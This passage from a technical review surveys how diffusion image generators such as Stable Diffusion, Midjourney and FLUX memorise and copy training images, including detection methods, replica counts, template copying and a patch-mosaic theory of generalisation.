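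Finding no copies from Stable Diffusion doesn't show that it never copies an image that appears only once in its training data. At the rate found for duplicated images (94 in 350,000), a set of 10,000 captions would yield between two and three copies on average, and none about 7% of the time. The result does rule out a rate like Imagen's, which would have produced dozens of copies.

### A search 2,000 times cheaper

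Generating 500 pictures for each caption takes far more compute than most researchers have. A few months later, Webster found a faster method that uses a single denoising step from pure noise. When Stable Diffusion is about to produce a copy, the picture is often recognisable after that step, whereas an ordinary prompt gives only a blur.

The first version of the test needs the model's own noise prediction. It starts from noise $\epsilon$ at scale $\sigma$, lets the denoiser $D$ guess the clean image for a caption $c$ in one step, and measures how far the guess is from the noise:

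$$\text{DCS}(c) = \lVert \sigma\epsilon - D(\sigma\epsilon, c)\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the caption may cause the model to produce a near-exact copy of a training image. The test runs the network once per caption, so Webster could apply it to all 2 million captions.

The second version needs only the pictures, but the user must be able to set the number of steps to one. It makes one-step pictures with four seeds, traces the edges in each, and counts the places where the same edges recur. A copy has sharp edges in the same places every time, while blurs have few edges, which do not line up. The test takes four runs of the network per caption. Generating 500 full pictures, even at 16 steps each, takes at least 8,000 runs, or 2,000 times as many.

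The edge test is crude and often gave false alarms on plain textures and backgrounds. On Stable Diffusion v1, Webster applied it only to the 30,000 captions that scored highest on the first test. Generating 500 pictures for the remaining suspect captions and looking for repeated images, as in the earlier study, removed many of the false alarms.

The two studies found about the same number of exact copies in Stable Diffusion v1. Webster also counted retrieval verbatims, listed below as retrieved copies, and templates, and covered five other models:

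| Model | Near-duplicates removed from training data? | Exact copies | Retrieved copies | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are versions of Stable Diffusion v1 that enthusiasts trained further, the first on pictures from Midjourney and the second for more realistic photographs. Both still reproduce images the original model memorised, so extra training on other pictures evidently does not remove memorisation. Realistic Vision produced more exact copies than the original.

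The counts for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney are minimums, because Webster tested these models only with prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion v1 and did not search for other images they had memorised. Webster entered about 100 of these prompts by hand into Midjourney, a commercial service, and got seven replicas. That is a high rate, but the prompts were already known to cause copying. Nobody outside the company knows what Midjourney was trained on, but the fact that it copied some of the same pictures suggests that its training data overlapped with Stable Diffusion's.

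### The first models, checked again in 2026

By October 2026, researchers had far longer lists of memorised prompts, but many entries were listed because a similarity score passed a cut-off, with no estimate of how often a score that high occurs by chance. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) estimated this rate in *The Null Is the Hard Part*. They used the 61 memorised images from the MemBench collection that they could still download, and the 1,826 prompts that lead to them. Their controls were training images that are also heavily duplicated but that Stable Diffusion v1.4 does not reproduce.

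Checking whether a generated picture resembles its own training image more than it resembles random images can produce many false positives. A caption describes its image, so even an original picture of a red car will look more like the red car in the training data than like a random photograph. This test wrongly reported 596 of 2,365 control images as memorised.

Majhi and Bagchi therefore compared like with like. For each memorised image they took the median SSCD score between the image and the pictures made from its prompts. They did the same for 300 control captions, and computed

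$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

If no control scores as high as the image, $p$ is 1/301, or about 0.003. They then chose which images to accept so that, on average, at most 5% of those accepted would be false alarms.

By this standard, Stable Diffusion v1.4 typically copies 36 of the 61 images. The median misses images that the model copies only occasionally, and using the highest score instead raises the number to about 46. About three quarters of the known cases therefore pass a strict test.

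Only 39 of the 1,826 pictures (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and these showed just 5 different images. By comparison, 45% of MemBench pictures pass an SSCD score of 0.5. The model often repeats an image's layout closely enough to pass that threshold while changing the pixels. The 2.1% figure may be too low, because a pixel distance also penalises small shifts and crops, but even prompts from a list of known triggers seldom produced a pixel-exact result.

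Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Realistic Vision copy largely the same images as v1.4. The same audit accepts 35 of the 61 for v1.5, and 32 of these are also among the 36 accepted for v1.4. It accepts 30 for Realistic Vision, and 29 of these are among the 36. However, v1.4 and v1.5 both continue the training of an earlier version, v1.2, and Realistic Vision is a further-trained v1.5. All three may have inherited the same copies from v1.2, so the overlap does not independently confirm that some images are easy to memorise.

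### The fall in Stable Diffusion 2

Webster's table lists 108 exact and retrieved copies combined for Stable Diffusion v1 and 4 for v2, though the paper's text gives the v2 count as zero. Unlike the figures for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney, the v2 count comes from a new search of the model, so the drop can't be explained by prompts that no longer work on the model.

Majhi and Bagchi reached a similar result with a different method. They matched captions to recover 164 training images for the known memorised prompts of Stable Diffusion 2, then tested whether the model copied each prompt's own image, and found no case where it did. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 pictures they generated copied one of the 164 images, usually a different image with the same layout as the prompt's own. The model was still reproducing these shared layouts, even though near-exact replicas had almost disappeared.

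Kim and No also found far fewer exact copies in v2.1. Three teams have now looked for replicas in the second generation, using methods that find many in the first, and found few or none. This is good evidence that the second generation copies less.

The reason for the fall is less clear. Stability AI removed near-duplicates from Stable Diffusion 2's training data with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone edits a picture slightly. Webster credits this step, while Kim and No credit the different padding that came with the new text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2 introduced both changes at once, so comparing it with the earlier generation of the model can't separate their effects.

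### SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Papers from 2026 often state that newer models copy less. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) says that verbatim copying is much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates, and Kowalczuk and colleagues make the same point. Both rely on research from 2023, when "newer" meant models such as Stable Diffusion 2. Cleaner data probably reduced copying in later models too, but nobody has shown by how much.

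Kim and No write that researchers have not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. Kowalczuk and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts, and that comparable studies of other models are not currently possible. Researchers therefore keep testing v1.4, which leaves newer models without prompt sets of their own.

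*Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) proposes a way to prevent copying and tests it on SDXL, the larger successor to Stable Diffusion 2. Because verified examples of memorised images in SDXL were scarce, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 51 images from Webster's list until it memorised them. The experiment can show whether the method works on a larger network, but not how often the released SDXL copies its original training data, because the researchers induced the memorisation themselves.

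For Stable Diffusion 3.5 there are some observations but no count of replicas. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a template that v1.4 reproduces but v3.5 only partly reconstructs. The v3.5 picture was distorted but still showed a person in the same pose, and the researchers could trace it to the original photograph because they already knew the template from v1.4. They warn that a failed reconstruction does not prove that the model has memorised nothing.

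The broadest comparison is *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for models that handle both images and text. It covers twelve image generators, including SDXL, FLUX, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and Amazon's Nova Canvas. The researchers drew 10,000 captions at random from a cleaned version of LAION's data and kept the 994 about named people and personal life. For each caption, they generated three pictures with the open models and one with the DALL·E models, then compared each picture with the caption's original training image. They conclude that pixel-level memorisation is "not evident".

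MMDT's test was too small to find replicas even where they exist. Carlini and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of the most duplicated captions and found one copied image per 3,700 captions. At that rate, a test of 994 captions would find a copy about one time in four. MMDT's chance was probably lower, because it used random captions and at most three pictures for each. The test also found no copies from Stable Diffusion v1.5, one of its twelve models, which certainly copies images, so finding none from FLUX doesn't show that FLUX is free of copying.

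The similarity scores in *MMDT* do not help much either, because they compare CLIP vectors, which respond mainly to the subject of a picture:

| Model | Average CLIP similarity to the training image |
|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 0.777 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.754 |
| SDXL | 0.752 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.741 |
| FLUX | 0.694 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.675 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.634 |

The researchers interpret higher scores as more memorisation and name Stable Diffusion 2 as the worst of the twelve models, although Nova Canvas scores higher in their table. Their interpretation implies that Stable Diffusion 2 memorises more than v1.5, which contradicts every count of replicas. A simpler explanation is that models that follow their prompts well score higher because they draw the right subject. DALL·E 3's low score may likewise reflect its tendency to produce artistic styles, as the researchers suggest.

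SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX could be properly searched for replicas, because their weights are available to download and Hong and colleagues' method of finding memorised prompts does not require the training data. No replicas from FLUX are known, mostly because no one has yet run such a search at scale.

### Closed commercial generators

Outsiders who test a closed generator lack its training data, and they either pay for each picture or face limits on how many they can make. They can still show that copying happens. Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, showed it for Imagen using access that the public did not have, and Webster showed it for Midjourney v4.

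Later evidence for Midjourney comes from *GenAI Confessions* (2025), a study of how to tell whether a picture was in a model's training data. It uses 10 images that version 6 appears to have memorised, many of them showing recognisable celebrities. So the problem did not end with version 4, but the researchers collected these images to test their own method. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many prompts it took to find them.

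Most published tests of OpenAI's newer generators do not measure how often they produce near-exact replicas. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), for example, reports how often generators refuse prompts that involve protected material. It covers OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1, Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Titan. Refusals limit what users see, but they are poor evidence about memorisation. A generator that refuses to draw a film character may still copy a stock photograph when asked for an office meeting, and one that agrees may draw the character in a scene that no training image contains.

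## Which parts of training images get copied?

Stable Diffusion can copy part of a training image into a picture that is otherwise new. The copied part may be a sofa, the room around a carpet or the person wearing a T-shirt. Searches for replicas compare whole images and miss most of these pictures, so researchers have had to look for copied objects and regions separately.

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues looked for copied objects in pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Under their definition, a generated picture replicates content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image. They ignore minor differences like those introduced by flipping or cropping images during training.

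The best detector on average over their ten datasets was a network called DINO, used with a rule they call the split product. This rule divides each picture's descriptor into chunks, compares the corresponding chunks of two pictures and keeps only the highest similarity. If three chunks score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.4 but the split product is 0.9, which reveals the matching region. But SSCD was much faster, so they used it to search the 12 million training images they had chosen.

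They drew 9,000 captions at random from those 12 million images, generated one picture from each, and looked up its nearest training image. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5. This is a rough estimate. The team reports a significant amount of copying above that score but did not confirm every case, and it searched less than 0.6% of the training data. For example, the model reproduced *The Scream*, but the search could not match it because the painting was outside the part of the data they searched.

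None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. The caption "Hill Country Castle by R Del Angel" produced a copy of a shop's product picture for a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan, with only the painting on the wall changed. A caption about the model Rosie Huntington-Whiteley at a 2015 Oscar party produced a picture whose background came from a photograph of the 2017 party. When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", the diffusion model drew one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

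Some generated images combine a foreground object from one training image with a background from another. In others, the model reproduces an object recognisably and in the same place, but with different pixels. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss this kind of copying, which Somepalli and colleagues call reconstructive memory.

### Shop pictures with one changeable part

The sofa is an example of template copying because it stays the same while the picture on the wall changes. Online shops produce many such images. A print-on-demand site, which prints a customer's chosen design on ordinary goods, usually photographs a blank product once and uses software to overlay each design. The resulting images are identical except in one region. Their captions likewise combine a fixed product name with a changing description.

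Webster first described the effect in images of carpets. Shaw Floors, a flooring brand, repeatedly shows the same furnished rooms with different carpets, and Stable Diffusion reproduces the rooms but changes the carpet's colour. The versions differ visibly, so they don't count as near-duplicates unless someone masks the carpet. Webster suggests this is why templates survived in Stable Diffusion 2 when exact copies had almost disappeared.

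A template has no single caption. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted Webster's 500 prompts into 12 groups by meaning, including one for Shaw Floors products. In an extended version of the paper, Di and colleagues (2025) generated 20 pictures from each of six Shaw Floors prompts, using the same random seed for each prompt. The prompts named different carpets but produced nearly the same rooms in the same order. The starting noise seems to have determined which room appeared, with the carpet's name making little difference.

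Copying a template can also keep an image from matching its prompt. Di and colleagues prompted the model for a foyer painted white and got one in blue or green tones.

### Ordinary prompts that return real people

Webster's prompts are training captions, often with product codes that nobody would type by chance. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tested whether everyday wording has the same effect. Without using the training data, they asked ChatGPT which print-on-demand shops appear in LAION-5B, then collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt", from March 2021 archives of the shops' sites. They added short descriptions such as "Galaxy", "Floral" or "blue" and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4, about 100 for each phrase.

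To find repeated layouts, the researchers masked the part of each picture that a shop would customise and compared the rest using CLIP. They flagged pairs with a similarity above 0.95 as possible repeats. The masking software often failed, so they also inspected pictures by eye. They traced many of the originals with Google Lens.

Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template, and the team identified 67 templates in total. This is a count of layouts, so it doesn't show what share of the 11,400 pictures were copies. In a smaller test with three seeds per phrase, 28 of the 43 produced a template, so a user would not need many attempts to get one.

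Several of the copied photographs show real people. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, and "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" led to a photograph from the online shop Redbubble. Unlike the prompt that returned Ann Graham Lotz's portrait, these prompts name nobody, so a user could publish the picture believing the face is invented. The people in the photographs had agreed to model clothes for a shop, but not necessarily to appear in generated images. Even when the image generator distorts a face, a tattoo, haircut or pose may identify the person.

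Yarkoni and colleagues judged copying partly by hand, so they checked their labels with 70 volunteers. Each volunteer saw 18 or 19 sets of one source image and two generated images, and chose which generated image, if either, contained copied elements. Their answers supported the labels. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks, but the task needs no expertise.

Phrases that produced templates from v1.4 also did so with DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4, and DeepFloyd IF reproduced some templates that v1.4 had not. When the team tried the phrases on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, all three copied some templates, though to a lesser extent. With Midjourney v6.1, for example, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still produced pictures that closely resemble the original photograph. The team gives no counts for these newer models and did not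 search for phrases specific to them, so it is not known how much template copying has fallen.

Users typed such phrases in 12,706 of 7.13 million collected Midjourney prompts, or about one in 560, and in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, or one in 2,200. The researchers ran 35 of the shortest of these prompts through v1.4. Known templates appeared for 8 of the 20 Midjourney prompts and 7 of the 15 Stable Diffusion prompts, including "Walter White wall mural", which names a television character. If all the prompts with these phrases produced templates at the same rates, about one in 1,400 Midjourney prompts and one in 4,700 Stable Diffusion prompts would do so. Longer prompts may produce them less often, but other product phrases would add to the total.

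### Blends, swaps and leaks

Yarkoni and colleagues also found pictures that combine parts of two or three training images. In one T-shirt picture, the tattoo came from one photograph and the hair from another. A patch mosaic would combine small patches from many more training images. In other cases, the model kept a room but replaced a lamp or a plant with a similar one in the same position. Measures that compare a generated picture with one training image at a time give lower scores to both the combined pictures and those with replaced objects.

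A model can also copy part of a template into an image of a different product. The prompt "Abstract Art Tank Top" produced an image with the background of a known T-shirt photograph. A shop might have used that photograph for both garments, so the team ran a test in which they controlled the training images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of coffee mugs with a few fixed backgrounds and then prompted it for tea cups. The tea cups appeared in front of either blends of the mug backgrounds or backgrounds with the same colours and textures. The cups had new shapes and were shown from above, a viewpoint absent from the training pictures. The model had therefore transferred part of a template to a product it had not seen with that template.

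### Local copying and the bright ending

In local copying, one region of a training image reappears inside an otherwise different picture. Templates are a common case. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) show a picture generated from a prompt that Webster had labelled as matching its training image, although only part of the picture is a copy.

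A whole-image score depends partly on what surrounds the copied region. Chen and colleagues found pairs of pictures that contained the same copied region but fell on opposite sides of SSCD's 0.5 cut-off because the rest of the picture differed. On images they had labelled by hand, SSCD reached an F1 score of 1.000 for whole-image copies and 0.940 for local ones. F1 combines missed copies and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

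Chen and colleagues then found a sign of copying in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that also shows where the copied region is. When the model generates an ordinary picture, the prompt's end token receives almost no attention at the last denoising step, and a map of its attention weights shows only faint edges or scattered points. When the model copies, the end token still receives strong attention in the copied region, which appears as a bright area on the map. They call this a bright ending and attribute it to overfitting, in which the model ties the image so closely to its caption that it still relies on the text when only fine details remain.

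To test the sign, the researchers generated 16 pictures for each of 300 memorised and 300 ordinary prompts, 9,600 in all. Attention to the end token was close to zero for the ordinary pictures and much higher for the copies. It was highest for whole-image copies, where the bright area covers more of the picture.

The map can serve as a mask that limits other measures to the copied region. One earlier way to detect copying averages the gap between the noise predictions made with and without the prompt. Chen and colleagues weight the gap by the mask $m$:

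$$\text{LD} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr)\odot m\bigr\rVert_2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

$T$ is the number of denoising steps included, and $N$ is the number of entries in the mask. Suppose a latent has four positions, and the gap is 0.8 at the copied position and 0 at the others. The ordinary measure is 0.8. With a mask of 1 at the copied position and 0 elsewhere, the masked measure is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, so a small copied region stands out more. If the mask has equally small values everywhere, as in an ordinary picture, the numerator and denominator shrink together and the masked measure stays the same.

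The table gives the share of local copies that each version detects when it wrongly flags 1% of the pictures that are not copies.

| Denoising steps included | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 56.0% | 92.6% |

The mask improves detection most at 50 steps, where the original measure does badly. At 10 steps, the setting anyone using the original measure would choose, that measure already detects 95.3% of local copies. The mask raises this to 98.5%, but it requires generating the whole picture first, because the bright ending appears most clearly at the last step.

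The evidence that Chen and colleagues' masks are accurate is indirect. The masks look right in the examples and improve detection, but the researchers did not compare them with hand-drawn outlines of the copied regions. The sign also works less well on the shop templates. A detector based on it was 59.5% accurate when Yarkoni and colleagues ran it on pictures made from product phrases. Their other figures (52.0% of flagged pictures were copies, and the detector found 72.2% of all copies) imply that about 57% of the pictures were not copies, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been about 57% accurate.

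### Foreground or background?

A partial copy is less serious if it shows a wall colour than if it shows an artwork or a face. Di and colleagues therefore built a measure called FB-Mem. It uses software to divide the generated picture and the training image into foreground and background, then computes separate similarities for the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds.

FB-Mem labels a picture a replica if its whole-image similarity reaches the cut-off. Otherwise it checks the foreground and then the background, and labels the picture by the first one to reach the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, a picture that scores 0.5 overall, 0.9 for the foreground and 0.3 for the background counts as a foreground copy.

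The similarity measure, MS-SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions, at several image sizes. Di and colleagues chose it partly because it took 24 seconds to compare one picture with 500 training images, while SSCD took more than five minutes. Because the positions have to match, FB-Mem can miss an object that the model has moved. This matters because Webster often saw patches of training images reappear unchanged in a different place.

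The team labelled 1,500 generated pictures by hand to choose between measures. SSCD gave a template copy a higher score than a picture with no copying about 99% of the time, but with the usual cut-offs it classified only 66% of these pictures correctly. SSCD evidently responds to the copied layout, but the usual cut-offs are badly placed for templates.

Di and colleagues then applied FB-Mem to pictures that v1.4 generated from Webster's 500 prompts. Many prompts led to copies of several training images, up to 17 when the team generated 20 pictures per prompt. Some of these may be versions of the same template, since Hong and colleagues counted only 111 distinct images in Webster's set. The team also tested several methods that change a model's weights to remove memorised images. Most eliminated over 90% of replicas, and background copies largely disappeared too, but foreground copies persisted.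 A method can therefore remove most replicas and still leave the more harmful copies in place.

Stable Diffusion 3 copied little when given the same 500 prompts. Di and colleagues point out that the newer model may have memorised images linked to other prompts, so the result doesn't show that it copies less overall.

### Characters, landmarks, paintings and styles

Two pictures of the same subject will look alike even if neither is a copy. Somepalli and colleagues examined this with a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by subject. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of 100 subjects and found no copies. The pictures of theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas were the most similar to the training data. Similarity was generally higher for subjects whose training photographs resembled one another.

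A model can draw a well-known character without copying any one training image. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reports that most of the models tested draw Nintendo's Mario when the prompt is just "video game plumber". Training images show Mario in many poses and scenes, so a model can learn what he looks like and draw him in a new one. That may still infringe copyright in the character, but it is not memorisation of a particular image. Models can also copy a particular film poster. When Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with a caption about a *Captain Marvel* poster, its picture had a similarity score above 0.5 with a training image of a poster for the film. A specific design is the likely source, because the heroine's costume alone would not explain the match.

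Landmarks show how strong a resemblance can become without a single source. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, found that the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" reliably produces the Bavarian castle but rarely a coaster. They collected 300 such prompts, pairing an artist, landmark or character with an everyday object. A vision-language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts, and they computed

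$$\text{score} = \frac{C_1 \times (5 - C_2)}{25} \times 100$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the landmark and the object. With five for the castle and one for the coaster, the score is 80. They count anything above 36 as dominance. The prompts were chosen for their effect on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but 85% of them also passed this level on SDXL, and 67% did on another newer model, PixArt.

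Jeong and Lee traced the effect to the similarity of the training images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 120 photographs of a landmark and found that the landmark crowded out other objects more when the photographs were more alike. The castle's white walls, towers and mountain setting look nearly the same in every photograph, so a generated castle will resemble many of them without necessarily copying one.

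When a prompt asks for a famous painting, its subject is a single image. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* and then removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left. Every picture still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. A generic subject would not explain that shape, so the model memorised the painting. The training data may contain many reproductions of it, however, and the match does not show which one the model used. Di and colleagues say such copying can be useful when the original is in the public domain, because the user gets an accurate picture.

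Style is harder to classify. Somepalli and colleagues tried about 20 artists, using prompts that named a painting and its painter. Some results reproduced the painting's composition, while others had new content in the painter's manner. Somepalli and colleagues excluded style from their definition of replication because judgements of it are highly subjective, copying a style typically doesn't count as infringement, and many photographs have no well-defined style. A new scene with an artist's usual brushwork and colours is therefore not a copy in the sense used here, unless it also reproduces a figure or a distinctive arrangement from a particular painting.

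## Are ordinary outputs mosaics of training images?

Most pictures from a diffusion model don't visibly reuse any training image, which is harder to explain in theory than copying. A denoiser that minimised its training loss perfectly on a finite dataset could generate only the images in that dataset. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) argue in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that small networks make new pictures because they fall short of this optimum in a particular way. The result is a patch mosaic, an image assembled from small patches of many training images. Their theory predicts the individual outputs of small networks well, but it is much weaker evidence about models like Stable Diffusion.

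### A perfect denoiser can only copy

Suppose the training set consists of $N$ images, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(N)}$. Adding noise at level $t$ spreads each one into a bell-shaped cloud of possible noisy images, with its centre at $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. The distribution of all noisy images is the average of these clouds:

$$p_t(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}\bigl(x;\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)},\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)I\bigr)$$

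The score, $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, equals the gradient of $p_t$ divided by $p_t$. The gradient of a single bell curve with centre $\mu$ and variance $v$ is the curve itself multiplied by $(\mu-x)/v$. Putting these together gives

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i(x)\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}-x\bigr)$$

$$W_i(x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\rVert^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(j)}\rVert^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}$$

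Every training image pulls the noisy image towards a scaled-down version of itself. The weight $W_i$ is the probability that the noisy image $x$ came from training image $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Kamb and Ganguli call a sampler that follows this formula the ideal score machine. It needs only the dataset, not a neural network.

For example, two training images might have one pixel each, with values −1 and +1, and the noisy value might be 0.2. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the centres are at about ±0.71. The weight on +1 is then exp(−0.257) / (exp(−0.257) + exp(−0.823)), or about 0.64. The best guess for the clean pixel is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, a compromise between the two images. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the centres are at about ±0.95 and the variance is only 0.1. For the same noisy value, the weight on +1 rises to about 0.98 and the best guess is 0.96.

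So the weights concentrate on one training image as the noise falls. Moving towards +1 also raises the weight on +1, which strengthens the pull in that direction. The sampler ends exactly on a training image, even when the training set contains a million photographs. For large images the weights concentrate very early, because any two photographs differ in so many pixels.

Trained networks behave differently from the ideal denoiser. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs that their network had not trained on, then denoised them in a single step with both the network and the ideal denoiser. The network kept the coarse structure of each photograph, while the ideal denoiser replaced the photograph with the nearest training image. The two gave similar results only at high noise levels. In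 *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) found that different networks depart from the ideal denoiser substantially and in similar ways, so random training error is a poor explanation for the difference.

### Locality and equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli trace the departure to two properties of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. The first is locality, meaning that the output at a pixel depends only on a limited patch around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then work out the most accurate score that a network with these properties could compute.

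Locality changes the weights. At pixel $q$ the best local score is

$$s_q(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i(x_{\Omega_q})\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}_q-x_q\bigr)$$

where $\Omega_q$ is the patch centred on $q$. The weight $W_i$ now compares only that patch of the noisy image with the patch at the same position in training image $i$. In the ideal score all pixels share one set of weights, but here each pixel has its own.

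An example with two pixels shows the effect. Let the training images be (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and the noisy image (0.2, −0.3), with $\bar\alpha_t$ at 0.9. The ideal score compares whole images and gives (−1, −1) a weight of 0.87, so both pixels move towards −1. If the score instead compares single-pixel patches, +1 gets a weight of 0.98 at the first pixel and −1 gets more than 0.99 at the second. The sampler then moves towards (+1, −1), which is not in the training set.

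Equivariance without locality achieves much less. It amounts to adding every shifted copy of every training image to the dataset, so the sampler can only produce training images that have moved sideways, up or down. Combined with locality, it gives

$$s_q(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{y\in P}W_y(x_{\Omega_q})\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_0-x_q\bigr)$$

Here $P$ contains every patch of the chosen size from every position in every training image, and $y_0$ is the central pixel of patch $y$. A patch from the top left of one photograph can now influence the bottom right of a new picture. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so $P$ would hold about 51 million patches.

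Kamb and Ganguli proved that if such a sampler converges, each pixel ends with exactly the value of the central pixel of one training patch, the one that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. Neighbouring patches overlap, so nearby pixels have to be consistent with one another, but distant parts of the picture can follow different training images.

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 by 3 pixels. An image is a possible output if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Black and white stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because six of the nine pixels in each patch have the same colour as the centre pixel. A lone black pixel on a white background does not. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the size of the image, whereas the ideal score machine could produce only the two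 training images.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models that work on discrete tokens instead of continuous pixel values. It also uses a simple count to show why small patches avoid memorisation. If each position has two possible values, there are 2⁶⁴ different 8-by-8 images but only 2⁹, or 512, different 3-by-3 patches, so a modest training set can include every patch many times and still include almost none of the possible images.

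### Tests on small trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). One network, a ResNet, is a plain stack of convolutional layers. The other, a U-Net, shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, which lets it combine information from distant regions. For each set-up, they drew 100 samples of starting noise, gave each one to both the network and the formula, and compared the two resulting pictures pixel by pixel.

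They measured agreement with r², where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the median r² for the patch theory and, in brackets, for the ideal score machine, which only copies training images.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 (0.61) | 0.94 (0.68) | 0.95 (0.42) | 0.96 (0.47) |
| U-Net | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.93 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.41) | 0.90 (0.55) |
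| U-Net with self-attention | not tested | not tested | 0.77 (0.48) | not tested |

The formula predicts individual pictures, which is a much harder test than matching the average properties of a model's output. The networks trained on clothing sometimes produce trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produces the same malformed garments from the same noise. In the last part of generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation at one trouser leg doesn't depend on how many other legs there are.

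The theory had to be changed to account for the U-Net's results on faces. CelebA's faces are centred, so eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every picture, and the U-Net evidently uses this. The formula fits the U-Net better when it matches patches only at the same position (0.90) than when it allows patches from anywhere (0.85).

The theory does not predict everything from the dataset alone. Kamb and Ganguli had no method for predicting the patch size at each noise level in advance, so they chose the sizes that best matched the trained networks. The patches start large and shrink to 3 by 3 pixels for the last few steps. Fitting the sizes can't by itself explain an r² of 0.95 on pictures with thousands of pixel values, but it does mean that the predictions rely partly on information from the networks being tested.

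Self-attention is a bigger problem because it lets every region of an image draw directly on every other region, which breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on an existing U-Net with self-attention, reusing the patch sizes from their ResNet. The fit fell to 0.77, though the theory still predicted 95% of the pictures better than the ideal score machine did. In the largest group of examples, the network's picture resembled the mosaic but contained a recognisable object, often with a smoother background. In other cases the network drew a coherent object that looked little like the prediction, and the theory does not explain where that coherence comes from.

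All of these pictures are at most 32 pixels on each side, and the networks took no text prompts, though some took category labels. Stable Diffusion's denoiser is also a U-Net, but it has self-attention, works on latents and takes in the prompt through cross-attention. Kamb and Ganguli restrict their claims to convolutional networks and leave attention to future work.

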